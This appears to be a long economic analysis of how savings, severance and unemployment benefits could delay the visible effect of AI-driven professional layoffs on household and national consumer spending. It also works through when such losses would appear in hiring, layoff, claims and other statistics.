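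Spending never stays exactly level, so the estimate also needs a threshold for "stable." Among Americans receiving unemployment benefits, average spending fell by 6% at the start of unemployment. Ganong and Noel (2016), in *How Does Unemployment Affect Consumer Spending?*, attributed a quarter of that fall to work-related expenses such as commuting. With a 5% threshold, the average household would count as unstable in the first month, partly because it no longer had those expenses. Here, spending counts as stable while it stays within 10% of its level before the layoff.

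### Three households

Household A has one earner, who takes home $10,500 a month and spends $9,000. She has $40,000 in liquid assets. Her employer pays three months of severance, and she then collects $1,950 a month, California's maximum unemployment benefit, for six months.

During the severance months she still saves $1,500 a month, so her liquid assets reach $44,500. After that she spends $7,050 a month more than she receives. She has $23,350 left six months after the layoff and $2,200 left after nine, when her benefits end. That pays for about another week, so she can maintain her spending for 9.2 months after the layoff.

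Her savings, severance and benefits total $83,200, which lasts 9.2 months at $9,000 a month. The total is the same whether she claims benefits at once, as California allows, or waits until the severance ends.

Her pay and spending are close to the averages for households headed by managers and professionals. Those households spent $103,905 in 2024, or about $8,660 a month, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures*. Their after-tax income in 2023 was $129,876, or about $10,820 a month, according to the agency's *Income After Taxes* series. Many of these households have two earners, but A's has only one. The three months of severance and the $40,000 are both assumptions. The severance is close to the fourteen weeks in Pave's example, and the $40,000 is between the typical cash balances of graduates and of the top tenth of earners.

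The official spending figure includes $16,526 a year in pension and Social Security contributions, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, and these largely stop when the paychecks do. Without them, the average household spends about $7,300 a month and takes home about $9,450. A could then keep up her spending for eleven months. But she may also have to start paying for health insurance. If that costs $1,650 a month, as it did for the employer in the earlier example, her spending after the severance rises to $8,950 and she could keep it up for nine and a half months. The estimate of $9,000 a month is therefore reasonable.

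Household B is the same as A except that it has $8,000 and no severance. Its money lasts 1.1 months, or about five weeks. Ganong and Noel note that benefits usually take a few weeks to arrive. If the first payment took a month, B would run out of cash a few days before it came.

B may be less extreme than it sounds. The Associated Press' *More Americans shift money from checking and savings to accounts with investment* (2025) cited JPMorganChase Institute research showing that the median checking and savings balance in the highest-income quarter of households was only a little above $8,000. That figure leaves out the investment accounts into which many of these households had been moving cash, so most of them probably have more to draw on than B does.

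Household C is A with a partner who brings in $5,000 of the $10,500. The layoff therefore removes only part of the household's income.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Liquid assets at the layoff | $40,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Severance | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| Partner's take-home pay | None | None | $5,000 |
| Monthly shortfall with benefits | $7,050 | $7,050 | $2,050 |
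| Monthly shortfall after benefits end | $9,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Months of cover | 9.2 | 1.1 | 17.1 |

The households also face different cuts when the money runs out. C has to cut its spending by only 44%, because the partner still has a salary. B still has its benefits but has to cut by 78%. A loses her benefits and the last of her savings within days of each other, and then has nothing to live on unless she borrows, sells something or withdraws retirement savings.

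C's advantage depends on their partner staying employed. If both were laid off on the same day, each with three months of severance and the same benefit, C's cover would fall from 17 months to 10.5.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes A's circumstances one at a time.

| Change to household A | Months of cover |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| No severance | 5.7 |
| $20,000 in liquid assets | 6.5 |
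| $80,000 in liquid assets | 13.7 |
| Florida's maximum benefit | 8.3 |
| Washington State's maximum benefit | 11.3 |
| Spending 5% lower from the first day | 9.7 |
| Spending 10% lower from the first day | 10.3 |
| $50,000 withdrawn from a 401(k) | 12.9 |
| New job at 30% less take-home pay when severance ends | 30.0 |

Losing her $31,500 severance would cost A more than losing half her savings, and a professional at a small firm may well get no severance. The threshold for stable spending hardly affects the result, since a household that immediately cut spending by 10%, the most the threshold allows, would last only one month longer than a household that cut nothing. To make her money last a full year, A would have to spend 23% less from the first day.

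The 401(k) row assumes that she keeps 66 cents of each dollar, as in the earlier example of a withdrawal late in a year of full pay. The basic formula leaves out retirement accounts because few people seem to draw on them after a layoff. According to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 89% of non-retired adults with family incomes of at least $100,000 had a tax-preferred retirement account in 2025. Among non-retired adults at all incomes who had been laid off, only 9% had cashed out retirement money in the previous year, and another 6% had borrowed from an account. Among those who had not been laid off, 4% had cashed out retirement money.

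Citrini Research imagines a surge in 401(k) withdrawals among homeowners with excellent credit who are struggling to pay their mortgages. That is possible in a long slump, and it would add months to the estimate. At recent rates of withdrawal, however, the estimate would not change for most households.

### A pay cut stays hidden much longer

In the last row of the table, A starts a new job when her severance ends and takes home 30% less, or $7,350 a month. She is $1,650 short every month instead of $7,050, so her $44,500 lasts another 27 months. Her spending could look normal for two and a half years after the layoff.

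Smaller pay cuts can stay hidden even longer. A used to save $1,500 a month, so she can absorb a 14% cut by saving nothing.

| Fall in take-home pay in the new job | Monthly shortfall | Months from the layoff until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | None | Never |
| 20% | $600 | 77 |
| 30% | $1,650 | 30 |
| 50% | $3,750 | 15 |

The 20% row is plausible for a graduate. Manning and Aguirre cite Braga (2018), who found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. Take-home pay usually falls by a smaller percentage than salary, because tax falls too.

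Each month without work uses up as much of A's savings as 4.3 months in the job that pays 30% less. If she searched for three months after her severance ended, her money would run out 20 months after the layoff instead of 30. If she searched for six, it would run out at ten months, barely later than if she had found no job.

Holding out for a better offer may not help much. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which people who received severance worth two months' earnings searched for longer but saw no economically significant gain in wages.

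These figures assume that the household does not plan ahead. Someone who knows that the lower salary is permanent would probably cut spending sooner, so the pay cut is likely to stay hidden for less than 30 months. Still, the pressure to cut spending is far weaker than in unemployment. A household that still has $30,000 can easily put off dealing with a $1,650 shortfall, especially if its members expect a raise or a better job.

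If displaced professionals mostly find new jobs at lower pay, their households could keep up their spending for years, which would hide the damage. If they stay unemployed for a long time, their spending would fall within months. Since losses vary so much from worker to worker, a single wave of layoffs would probably produce both patterns.

### Households cut before the money runs out

The formula assumes that a household makes no cuts until its account is empty. Average spending in the bank studies fell much earlier, so months of cover are an upper limit on how long spending stays level.

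The studies in the previous section give a rough idea of how far below that limit A would be. When her severance ends, her monthly income falls by $8,550, from $10,500 to $1,950. In the Danish study, households with at least two months' income in liquid assets cut their spending by 11% of their lost income. At that rate, A would cut $940 a month, or 10% of her spending, which puts her at the threshold. In Ganong and Noel's study, the third of households with the most savings cut their spending by 24 cents for each dollar of lost income. At that rate, A would cut $2,050 a month, or 23% of her spending.

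| If A cuts her spending when severance ends | Cut | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 9.2 |
| At the Danish rate | 10% | 10.0 |
| At the American rate | 23% | 11.1 |

In the last row, A has money for eleven months, but her spending is stable for only three. The American rate may be too high for her because it comes from households that had lost about 17% of their income while on benefits, and A has lost 81%. People may not cut their spending in the same proportion when the loss is so much larger. The Danish rate may be too low, since Danish workers could count on benefits for up to two years and had less reason to worry about running out of money.

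The earlier guess was that a professional with six months of savings would cut spending by 5–10% at first, then slowly cut more. If she started with a 7% cut and added a little under one percentage point each month, she would cross the 10% threshold three or four months after her pay stopped. With three months of severance first, she would cross it six or seven months after the layoff.

In Ganong and Noel's model, about a third of the households still unemployed when benefits ran out are present-biased. These households would come closest to the upper limit, but such people rarely save much, so many would look more like B.

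### Professionals and clerical workers

A has more cash than the typical graduate. The median for families with a bachelor's degree was $23,370 in 2022, which would cover A's spending for 3.3 months without severance and seven months with three months of severance. A reasonable range for a professional household with one salary is therefore three to nine months, with A at the top. If a partner brings in $5,000 a month, the same $23,370 lasts about nine months without severance and thirteen with it.

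Some professional households would not be able to maintain their spending for even three months. According to the Federal Reserve, a quarter of adults with family incomes of at least $100,000 in 2025 had not set aside enough to cover three months of expenses.

Many people would also find work before they reached the limit. Ganong and Noel found that about 19% of benefit recipients who were still unemployed found a job in the month before their final month of benefits. If professionals found jobs at that rate every month, about half would still be looking after three months and 15% after nine. The rate could be much lower if AI were shrinking their whole occupation, and more of them would then use up their savings.

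The clerical worker in this estimate earns $50,000 a year, takes home about $3,400 a month and spends all of it. Spending all take-home pay is consistent with the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). The second-lowest fifth of households by income spent an average of $51,405 in 2025, more than their average pre-tax income of $46,080, although this group includes retired people living on savings. The highest fifth spent only 56% of their pre-tax income.

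The clerical worker gets the same $1,950 monthly benefit as A, but it covers 57% of her spending, compared with 22% of A's. She is $1,450 short each month. With $8,200, the median balance for all American families, she could cover that gap for 5.7 months, the same as A without severance. With $1,000, roughly the median checking and savings balance for the lowest-income quarter in the JPMorganChase data, she could cover it for three weeks.

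She is probably nearer the lower figure, because people who spend everything they earn rarely have much saved. The Federal Reserve found that 13% of adults who never had money left at the end of the month had three months of expenses saved, compared with 86% of those who always had money left. One to three months is a reasonable guess for a clerical worker in her position, and up to six for those who have managed to save.

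Her spending would also start to fall much sooner. Among Ganong and Noel's households, the third with the least savings cut spending by 46 cents for each dollar of lost income. For her, that is about $670 a month, or 20% of her spending, starting in the first month. At the American rate, A would make a slightly larger cut, but three months later. A's job loss stays hidden for longer mainly because of her severance. Her savings make the cut smaller and give her longer before she has to stop spending altogether.

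### Two or three quarters

Citrini's claim that high earners could keep up "the appearance of normalcy" for two or three quarters is about right as an estimate of how long their money would last. A's money would last just over three quarters. A household in the top tenth by income, with the typical $111,600 in cash and California unemployment benefits but no severance, could keep spending about $15,600 a month for nearly eight months. Three months of severance would extend that to about eleven.

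Citrini's estimate of how long spending would stay level is too long for a professional who is out of work and has no partner's salary. Without severance, one quarter is more likely, and some households would cut spending by more than 10% as soon as their pay stopped. With three months of severance, two quarters is plausible. Three quarters would take an unusually large package, like Cloudflare's, or a household that ignored its falling savings until they ran out. Elsewhere in the essay, Citrini writes that savings let white-collar workers maintain their spending "for a few months," which fits the evidence better.

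Two or three quarters is too short an estimate for two other groups. C could use its savings to keep spending steady for well over a year, and a professional who quickly takes a job at 20% or 30% less pay could go several years before running out of savings.

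## From single households to national spending

The single-earner household in the previous estimate could keep its spending close to normal for months and then have to cut almost everything. National spending would not follow that path, because layoffs are spread over many months and displaced households are a small part of the country. At any moment, some of those households would still be on severance while others would have run out of money long ago.

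### Adding up the monthly groups

The national shortfall is the sum of the spending cuts of everyone displaced so far, grouped by the month in which they lost their jobs:

shortfall(t) = N(1) · c(t) + N(2) · c(t − 1) + … + N(t) · c(1)

N(1) is the number of households displaced in the first month, N(2) the number in the second, and so on. c(k) is how much less a household spends in the kth month after its layoff than it did before.

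Suppose another 40,000 professional households lose a job each month. Each used to spend $9,000 a month, and each cuts its spending by 10% for nine months and 40% after that, so c is $900 at first and $3,600 later. The 40% is an assumed average over households with no money left, households living on a partner's salary and households in which the worker has taken a lower-paid job. After six months, six monthly groups are spending $900 less per household, and the shortfall is 6 × 40,000 × $900 = $216 million a month. After eighteen months, nine groups are spending $900 less per household and nine are spending $3,600 less, so the shortfall is $1.62 billion a month.

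Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reported that core white-collar sectors, with 34 million jobs, had lost an average of 19,000 jobs a month since April 2023. That is a net figure, so more people than that lost jobs, but the layoffs in this example would still mean a much worse market for professionals.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that measures national income and spending, reported in *Personal Income and Outlays, August 2026* (2026) that consumer spending rose $190.8 billion, or 0.9%, that month. Personal saving was $990.2 billion, or 4.1% of after-tax income. These annual rates imply national consumer spending of about $22 trillion a year, or $1.83 trillion a month. The table compares the example with one in which the same households have no savings, severance or benefits and cut spending by 40% at once.

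| Months since the layoffs began | Households displaced so far | Monthly shortfall in the example | Share of consumer spending | Monthly shortfall if all cut 40% at once | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240,000 | $0.22 billion | 0.01% | $0.86 billion | 0.05% |
| 12 | 480,000 | $0.76 billion | 0.04% | $1.73 billion | 0.09% |
| 18 | 720,000 | $1.62 billion | 0.09% | $2.59 billion | 0.14% |
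| 24 | 960,000 | $2.48 billion | 0.14% | $3.46 billion | 0.19% |

Savings reduce the shortfall considerably, but it is tiny either way. Even if all 720,000 households had stopped spending on the day of the layoff, national spending after eighteen months would be only 0.35% lower, instead of 0.09%. The August increase alone added about $16 billion to monthly spending, ten times the eighteen-month shortfall. *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that spending then stalled in October. A 0.09% loss that built up over a year and a half would be impossible to detect among swings of that size. At this pace of layoffs, the job losses are hidden far more by their small number than by savings.

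The example also shows no sudden drop in national spending. The shortfall grows by $36 million a month until the first group reaches its tenth month, and by $144 million a month after that. With the immediate 40% cut, it grows by $144 million a month from the start. From the tenth month on, savings delay the national shortfall by a fixed 6.75 months. This is a quarter less than the nine months of cover because households had already made a quarter of the eventual cut.

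### How many layoffs it would take

We assume that economists would start looking for a cause once national spending fell 1% short, or about $18.3 billion a month. Reaching that point within eighteen months would take roughly 450,000 displaced households a month, or 8 million in total. The next table uses Goldman Sachs' estimate that AI will displace 15 million workers to give a sense of when that might happen. It treats each worker as a separate household like those in the example and assumes that nobody recovers.

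| Period over which 15 million lose their jobs | Layoffs a month | Months until a 1% shortfall, in the example | Months if all cut 40% at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 125,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Three years | 417,000 | 19 | 12 |
| Two years | 625,000 | 15 | 8 |

If the job losses happened over two or three years, savings would delay the warning considerably, from eight months to fifteen, while the labor market lost jobs at least as fast as in 2007–09. If the losses were spread over ten years, savings would hardly matter, because the shortfall in spending would take years to become visible with or without them.

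The assumption that nobody recovers is the weakest part of this calculation. If displaced professionals returned to their old spending at 19% a month, the job-finding rate used in the previous section, the shortfall from 40,000 layoffs a month would never exceed about $275 million, because people would eventually recover as fast as others were laid off. If only 5% a month found equally good work, the shortfall would level off at about $2.1 billion, nearly eight times as much. Whether it ever shows in national spending depends more on how long people stay out of work than on what they have saved, and most of all on the pace of layoffs, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

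The calculation also leaves out knock-on effects. When 720,000 households stop eating out, restaurants lose income and may lay off staff who have almost no savings. That would make the shortfall larger and bring it forward, but at 40,000 layoffs a month it would stay below 0.2% even if it doubled.

### Forecasting when a buffer runs out

Economists have already tried to predict when Americans would use up a pool of savings. During the pandemic, households saved far more than usual because they received government payments and had fewer ways to spend money. Economists measured these "excess savings" by adding up the monthly gaps between what people saved and what they would have saved if the earlier trend had continued. When the total began to fall, many forecasters expected consumer spending to weaken once the excess savings were gone.

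Hamza Abdelrahman and Luiz Oliveira of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published a widely followed estimate of pandemic excess savings, which they calculated had peaked at about $2.1 trillion in August 2021. In May 2023 they calculated that about $500 billion was left and expected it to support spending at least into the fourth quarter of that year. In August they expected it to run out during the third quarter. BEA then revised its income and spending data, and in November they estimated that $430 billion had still been left in September, enough to last into the first half of 2024. They eventually estimated that the savings ran out in March 2024.

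The predicted date moved by about two quarters within a few months, even though the forecasters had national accounts data. Much of the uncertainty came from the trend in the share of income that people wanted to save, which nobody can observe. Assuming a share one percentage point lower would have added about $200 billion a year to the estimate.

The larger error was about what would happen next, because spending did not slump when the money ran out. In November 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Top analyst sees ‘genuine cracks for mid- to lower-end consumers’* that Morgan Stanley Wealth Management still saw consumer spending growing at a steady 5% to 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. Most people had kept their jobs and could live on their pay. A displaced worker whose savings run out has no salary to fall back on, so the precedent is poor evidence that an AI shock would end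 as gently. It is better evidence about timing. A national pool of money can reach zero long after many households have spent their share, and an estimate such as the nine months in the example could easily be wrong by a quarter or two.

### The weight of top earners

Citrini's essay relies on the claim that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Estimates near half come from the research firm Moody's Analytics. Its chief economist, Mark Zandi, derives spending by income group from the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances and its accounts of household wealth. Pringle (2025) reported in *The economy is reliant on the ‘fortunes of the well-to-do’ says Moody’s* that Zandi found spending by the bottom 80% of households, those earning less than about $175,000, had only kept pace with inflation since the pandemic, while nearly all the real growth had come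 from the top fifth.

The direction is plausible, but the share is open to dispute. Moody's had to infer spending because the Federal Reserve's survey did not cover it until 2025. That year's averages, which exclude housing, were $138,800 for the top tenth and $48,700 for all families, so the top tenth's share was about 28%. That figure may be too low. Multiplied by about 135 million households, the survey average comes to less than $7 trillion, far below BEA's total even without housing, and the rich may account for a disproportionate share of the missing spending.

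Morgan Stanley's figures also fit badly with the top tenth of households doing more than half of all consumer spending. Lisa Shalett, its chief investment officer for wealth management, put the share of middle- and lower-income consumers at 40%. If that group is the lower 60% of households, as seems likely, the upper 40% do the other 60% of spending. If the top tenth did more than half of all spending, the next three tenths would do less than 10%, which is less per household than poorer households spend. A share between 30% and 50% for the top tenth is more plausible.

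The dispute has a limited effect on this calculation, which uses what displaced households themselves spent. If all 40,000 households a month came from the top tenth and spent $15,600 each, the shortfall after eighteen months would be $2.8 billion, or 0.15% of national spending. The top tenth's share matters more for estimating the effects of other things that could change their spending, especially stock prices.

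According to Federal Reserve figures cited by Pringle, the assets of the wealthiest tenth of households grew by about $4.2 trillion in the year to early 2025. If these households spent an extra three cents a year for each dollar gained, a common rule of thumb for stock wealth, consumer spending would rise by $10 billion a month. That is six times the example's shortfall after eighteen months. Even one cent on the dollar would more than cover the shortfall.

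Stock gains could hide AI layoffs in consumer data better than laid-off workers' savings could. If investors expect companies to earn more with fewer staff, share prices could rise for the same reason that layoffs do. The effect would last only as long as the gains. A sharp fall in the market would cut spending by rich households where no one had lost a job, so consumer data could look alarming while layoffs were still modest.

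### Fear among people who still have jobs

Precautionary saving by people who still have jobs could lower spending before any layoff. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Those who used generative AI at work put it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who did not.

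Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Of the workers who used AI at work, 40% put their risk below 5%, while 10% put it above 50%. Workers also feared far more job loss than had occurred. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on moves from work into unemployment.

Small spending cuts by people who still have jobs could reduce consumer spending more than the layoffs in the example. If the 34 million people in core white-collar jobs each spent about $6 less a month, the total would match the shortfall after six months of layoffs. At $48 each, it would match the shortfall after eighteen months. One in ten of the AI users thought they would more likely than not lose their job. If the same share of core white-collar workers were frightened enough to cut 5% from monthly spending of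 $9,000, consumer spending would fall by $1.5 billion a month, even with no layoffs.

Evidence that people act on fears of losing their jobs comes mostly from those who did lose them, such as the American workers who cut their food spending beforehand. Many of them probably had specific reasons to worry, such as a struggling employer, and a general fear of AI may affect spending less. Someone who tells a survey they have a 20% chance of losing their job may not save any more.

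So far, the national figures show little sign of it. In November 2025, the University of Michigan's consumer survey recorded its gloomiest expectations for employment since 1980, and Morgan Stanley thought AI was part of the reason, even among high earners. But spending kept growing. The saving rate was 3.6% in BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026) and 4.1% the following August, compared with a 40-year average of 6.4%.

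That half-point rise is worth about $10 billion a month, again several times the example's shortfall. Spending stalled in October 2026 even though BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) showed personal income up 0.7%, so households must have saved more. Fear of AI could be one reason, but people also often pause after a burst of buying, and one month of data isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

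### Citadel Securities' reply

A different objection to the Citrini scenario is that national spending need not fall even if many professionals lose their pay. Two days after Citrini posted its essay, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). Its central argument rests on the national accounting identity that total output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI raises output, at least one of those must rise too, so output cannot surge while total demand collapses.

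This is correct as accounting, but it doesn't guarantee that output will rise. AI raises what an economy could produce, but companies can produce less than that if customers buy less. Measured output then falls with demand, and the accounts still balance. This happens in Citrini's story, where the economy shrinks for two quarters. The identity also doesn't determine which part of demand rises. Output could grow because of data center construction while consumer spending fell.

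Citadel Securities also argued that the wages companies save do not disappear, because owners can reinvest, distribute or spend the profits, or pay tax on them. The household in the example took home $10,500 a month, which implies a salary of around $180,000. During the first nine months it cuts its spending at a rate of $10,800 a year, or 6% of the salary its employer no longer pays. Afterwards it cuts $43,200 a year, or 24%. As a rough test, total demand holds up if the company, its suppliers and its shareholders spend at least that share of the money saved. This threshold is low, and an employer that spent $60,000 of the salary on AI services would meet it alone, provided that the money stayed in the country and its recipients spent it.

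Consumer spending would recover much less than total demand. AI services bought by a company count as business costs, and the data centers behind them count as investment, with some of the money going to foreign chipmakers. Shareholders spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do. Shalett cited Oxford Economics estimates that the poorest fifth of Americans spend more than six times as much of an extra dollar as the richest fifth. Displaced professionals are well above the poorest fifth, so the gap between them and shareholders would be smaller. If a household exhausts its savings and stops spending, the threshold rises to 60% of the lost salary, which is much harder to meet.

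Citadel Securities has some historical support, since earlier technologies raised incomes in the long run. But Lichtenberg described a counterexample that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised with the *Financial Times*. In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, even though output and demand balanced in the national accounts throughout. The economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause."

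Citadel Securities overstated what a lasting fall in demand would require, listing conditions that included near-total replacement of labor, no government response and no limits on computing power. A painful but temporary slump requires a much smaller shock than a permanent one. In the 2007–09 recession, 15.4 million people lost their jobs, even though most workers were not replaced and the government still had options left.

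Citadel Securities makes a better case about speed. It argued that companies adopt technology slowly at first and that heavy use of AI would raise the price of computing until human labor was cheaper for some tasks. It also noted that postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of American workers using generative AI on the job leveled off in the mid-to-high 30% range during 2025. That fits a slow spread, although a model can replace a team without most workers using it. The unemployment rate fell from 4.28% when the firm wrote to 4% in November 2026. Nine months is a short test for a scenario set in 2028, but the firm's view has matched events more closely so far. If it is right about speed, AI layoffs would be closer to 40,000 a month than 400,000, and the shortfall in national spending would stay too small to see.

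### People who never get the job

The calculations so far begin with someone losing a salary, but a company can also shrink without displacing anyone, by not replacing people who quit or retire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. They attributed the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

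About 700,000 of the 1.5 million-job gap is an actual decline since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other roughly 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the earlier growth had continued, so that number depends on how the researchers drew the trend line. They also warned that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring could explain part of the gap. The gap does not measure how many people lost jobs to AI, and many of the people who might have held these jobs presumably work elsewhere.

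Payroll records show more clearly that young workers in AI-exposed jobs are missing out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

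Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) disputed an earlier version of the study and argued that rising interest rates explained the gap better than AI did. The gap has since widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The evidence that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has slowed is fairly strong, but it is unclear how much of the slowdown AI caused.

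A new graduate who has never had a professional job gets no severance and usually no unemployment benefits, because states base those on past earnings. If she would have spent $3,500 a month on her own but lives with her parents and spends $1,500, her card statements show no drop in spending. Event studies of job loss would also leave her out, because she hasn't lost a job.

If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs meant one person spending $2,000 less a month, consumer spending would be $3 billion a month lower, or 0.16%. That is nearly twice the shortfall from eighteen months of layoffs in the example. It is an upper estimate, since many of these people have other work. The shortfall would also have built up over about three and a half years, growing by roughly $70 million each month, so it would appear only as slightly slower growth, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with savings.

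Parents who lost their jobs would run out of savings sooner if they were also supporting a grown child who could not find work. Suppose the single-earner household in the previous section spent $1,500 a month supporting such a child. If the parent lost her job, the household would save nothing during the three months of severance and then spend $8,550 a month more than it received in benefits. Her money would last 7.7 months instead of 9.2.

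## Which statistics would show AI job losses, and when

Consumer spending would be among the last statistics to show a wave of professional layoffs. Companies stop advertising jobs and announce cuts long before their former staff run out of savings, and several other statistics change in between. Knowing the order of these changes helps separate the delay caused by savings from the delays caused by notice periods, severance and slow publication of data.

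### From the decision to the data

Suppose an insurer decides in early January to use AI to replace 200 of the 500 people at its head office. It stops hiring at once and gives the 200 people 60 days' notice at the start of February. They leave at the start of April with three months of severance. One of them is the single earner in household A from the earlier estimate, whose money lasts 9.2 months after her last day. The table shows the estimated number of months from the decision until her job loss would start to affect each statistic.

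| Statistic | Months after the decision | Reason for the delay | What it misses about professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 0 | Taking down an advertisement is quick | Some companies advertise jobs they don't mean to fill |
| Hires | 0–2 | People who have already accepted offers still start work | A job at half the old salary counts as a full hire |
| Announced layoffs | 1 | The company tells staff and investors once it has a plan | Quiet cuts, and the real reason for public ones |
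| WARN notices | 1 | The law requires 60 days' notice | Layoffs too small for the law to cover |
| Payrolls | 3–6 | Monthly severance keeps people in the count | Moves into worse-paid jobs |
| Unemployment rate for professionals | 3–6 | People count once they stop work and start looking | Freelancers, and people who have stopped looking |
| Initial UI claims | 3–6 | Some people wait until severance ends | People who never apply |
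| Continuing UI claims | 3–6 | Many states withhold benefits during severance | People whose benefits have run out |
| Income-tax withholding | 3–6 | Employers also withhold tax from severance | Losses that other people's bonuses outweigh |
| Bank balances | 6 | Severance keeps them up | Investments held elsewhere |
| Retirement withdrawals | 6–12 | People use their cash first | The large majority who never make one |
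| Long-term unemployment | 9–12 | It takes 27 weeks of searching to qualify | Anyone who takes a short contract |
| Card debt | 12 | Few people borrow while they still have cash | Households that cut spending instead |
| Mortgage arrears | 14 | She can pay until January, and a loan is 30 days late in March | Owners who sell or have a partner's salary |
| National consumer spending | 18 or more | Displaced households are a small part of the total | Almost any wave of layoffs that isn't very large |

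The ranges of three to six months depend on whether the insurer pays severance in one check or every month, and on whether she looks for work and claims benefits straight away. Her household would probably cut its spending in July, when the severance ends. National spending would show the losses last because few households would be in her position. In the earlier calculation, even 625,000 layoffs a month took fifteen months to produce a 1% shortfall.

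Publication adds a further delay, which varies by statistic. The Treasury reports tax withholding every business day, and the Labor Department reports unemployment claims every week. Figures on job openings and hires come out more than a month after the period they cover, and the main figures on mortgage arrears are quarterly. A statistic that responds early to job losses can therefore be published after one that responds later.

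### Hiring

Savings and severance can't hide a fall in hiring, because hiring depends on employers rather than on the people who lose their jobs. Hiring was steady as of July 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.1 million hires, the same as in April, and 7.3 million job openings.

The figures for professionals are much less steady. In April, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded an increase of 668,000 job openings in professional and business services, which was most of the national increase. In July, hires in the same group fell by 188,000. The group includes temporary staff and office cleaners as well as lawyers, engineers and consultants, so neither figure is strong evidence about professionals until several months show the same trend.

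A lasting fall in hiring would not prove that AI was displacing professionals, because higher interest rates can also reduce hiring, as the dispute over missing jobs and young workers shows. Steady hiring would be stronger evidence against displacement than a fall would be for it, since a company that is replacing its professionals with software has little reason to keep recruiting them.

### Announced cuts and the AI label

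Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts in November and 692,510 in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier.

Most of that fall comes from the government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794 after the federal reductions of 2025. Without government, the total fell by about a quarter. But announced cuts rose in two industries that employ many professionals. In technology, they rose 16% to 178,450. In insurance, they more than doubled to 13,921 for the year, including 5,711 in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record.

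The firm also counts the cuts that employers blame on AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports 20,992 of these in November, more than 16 times October's number, and 142,393 for the year so far. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) puts the total through July at 112,713, which leaves only about 8,700 for August, September and October together. The count therefore averaged about 16,000 a month through July and less than 3,000 over the next three months, then jumped to about 21,000 in November. These swings mostly reflect the timing of a few large announcements.

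An announcement can also come years before the layoffs. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of the affected workers may keep their jobs for another three years, and many probably work in factories and warehouses, not offices.

Employers have reasons both to blame AI for layoffs and to avoid mentioning it. An analysis by Brookings points out that blaming AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how AI will save them money. But a company that fears bad publicity or an anxious workforce may not mention AI. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, noted that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, "not just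 technology companies." Those companies have less to gain from looking like AI pioneers, which makes their explanation a little more believable.

Even if AI caused every job cut that employers attributed to it, the total would be small. It averages about 12,900 announced cuts a month, which is less than 1% of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges that US employers made in April and about a third of the 40,000 a month in the earlier spending example.

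Economists can compare occupations instead of relying on employers' explanations. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is the net effect of losses in occupations where AI can replace people and gains of about 9,000 jobs a month in occupations where it makes them more productive. It leaves out some of the hiring for data centers, so the true loss was probably smaller. It also includes people whom companies never hired, so it doesn't measure layoffs alone.

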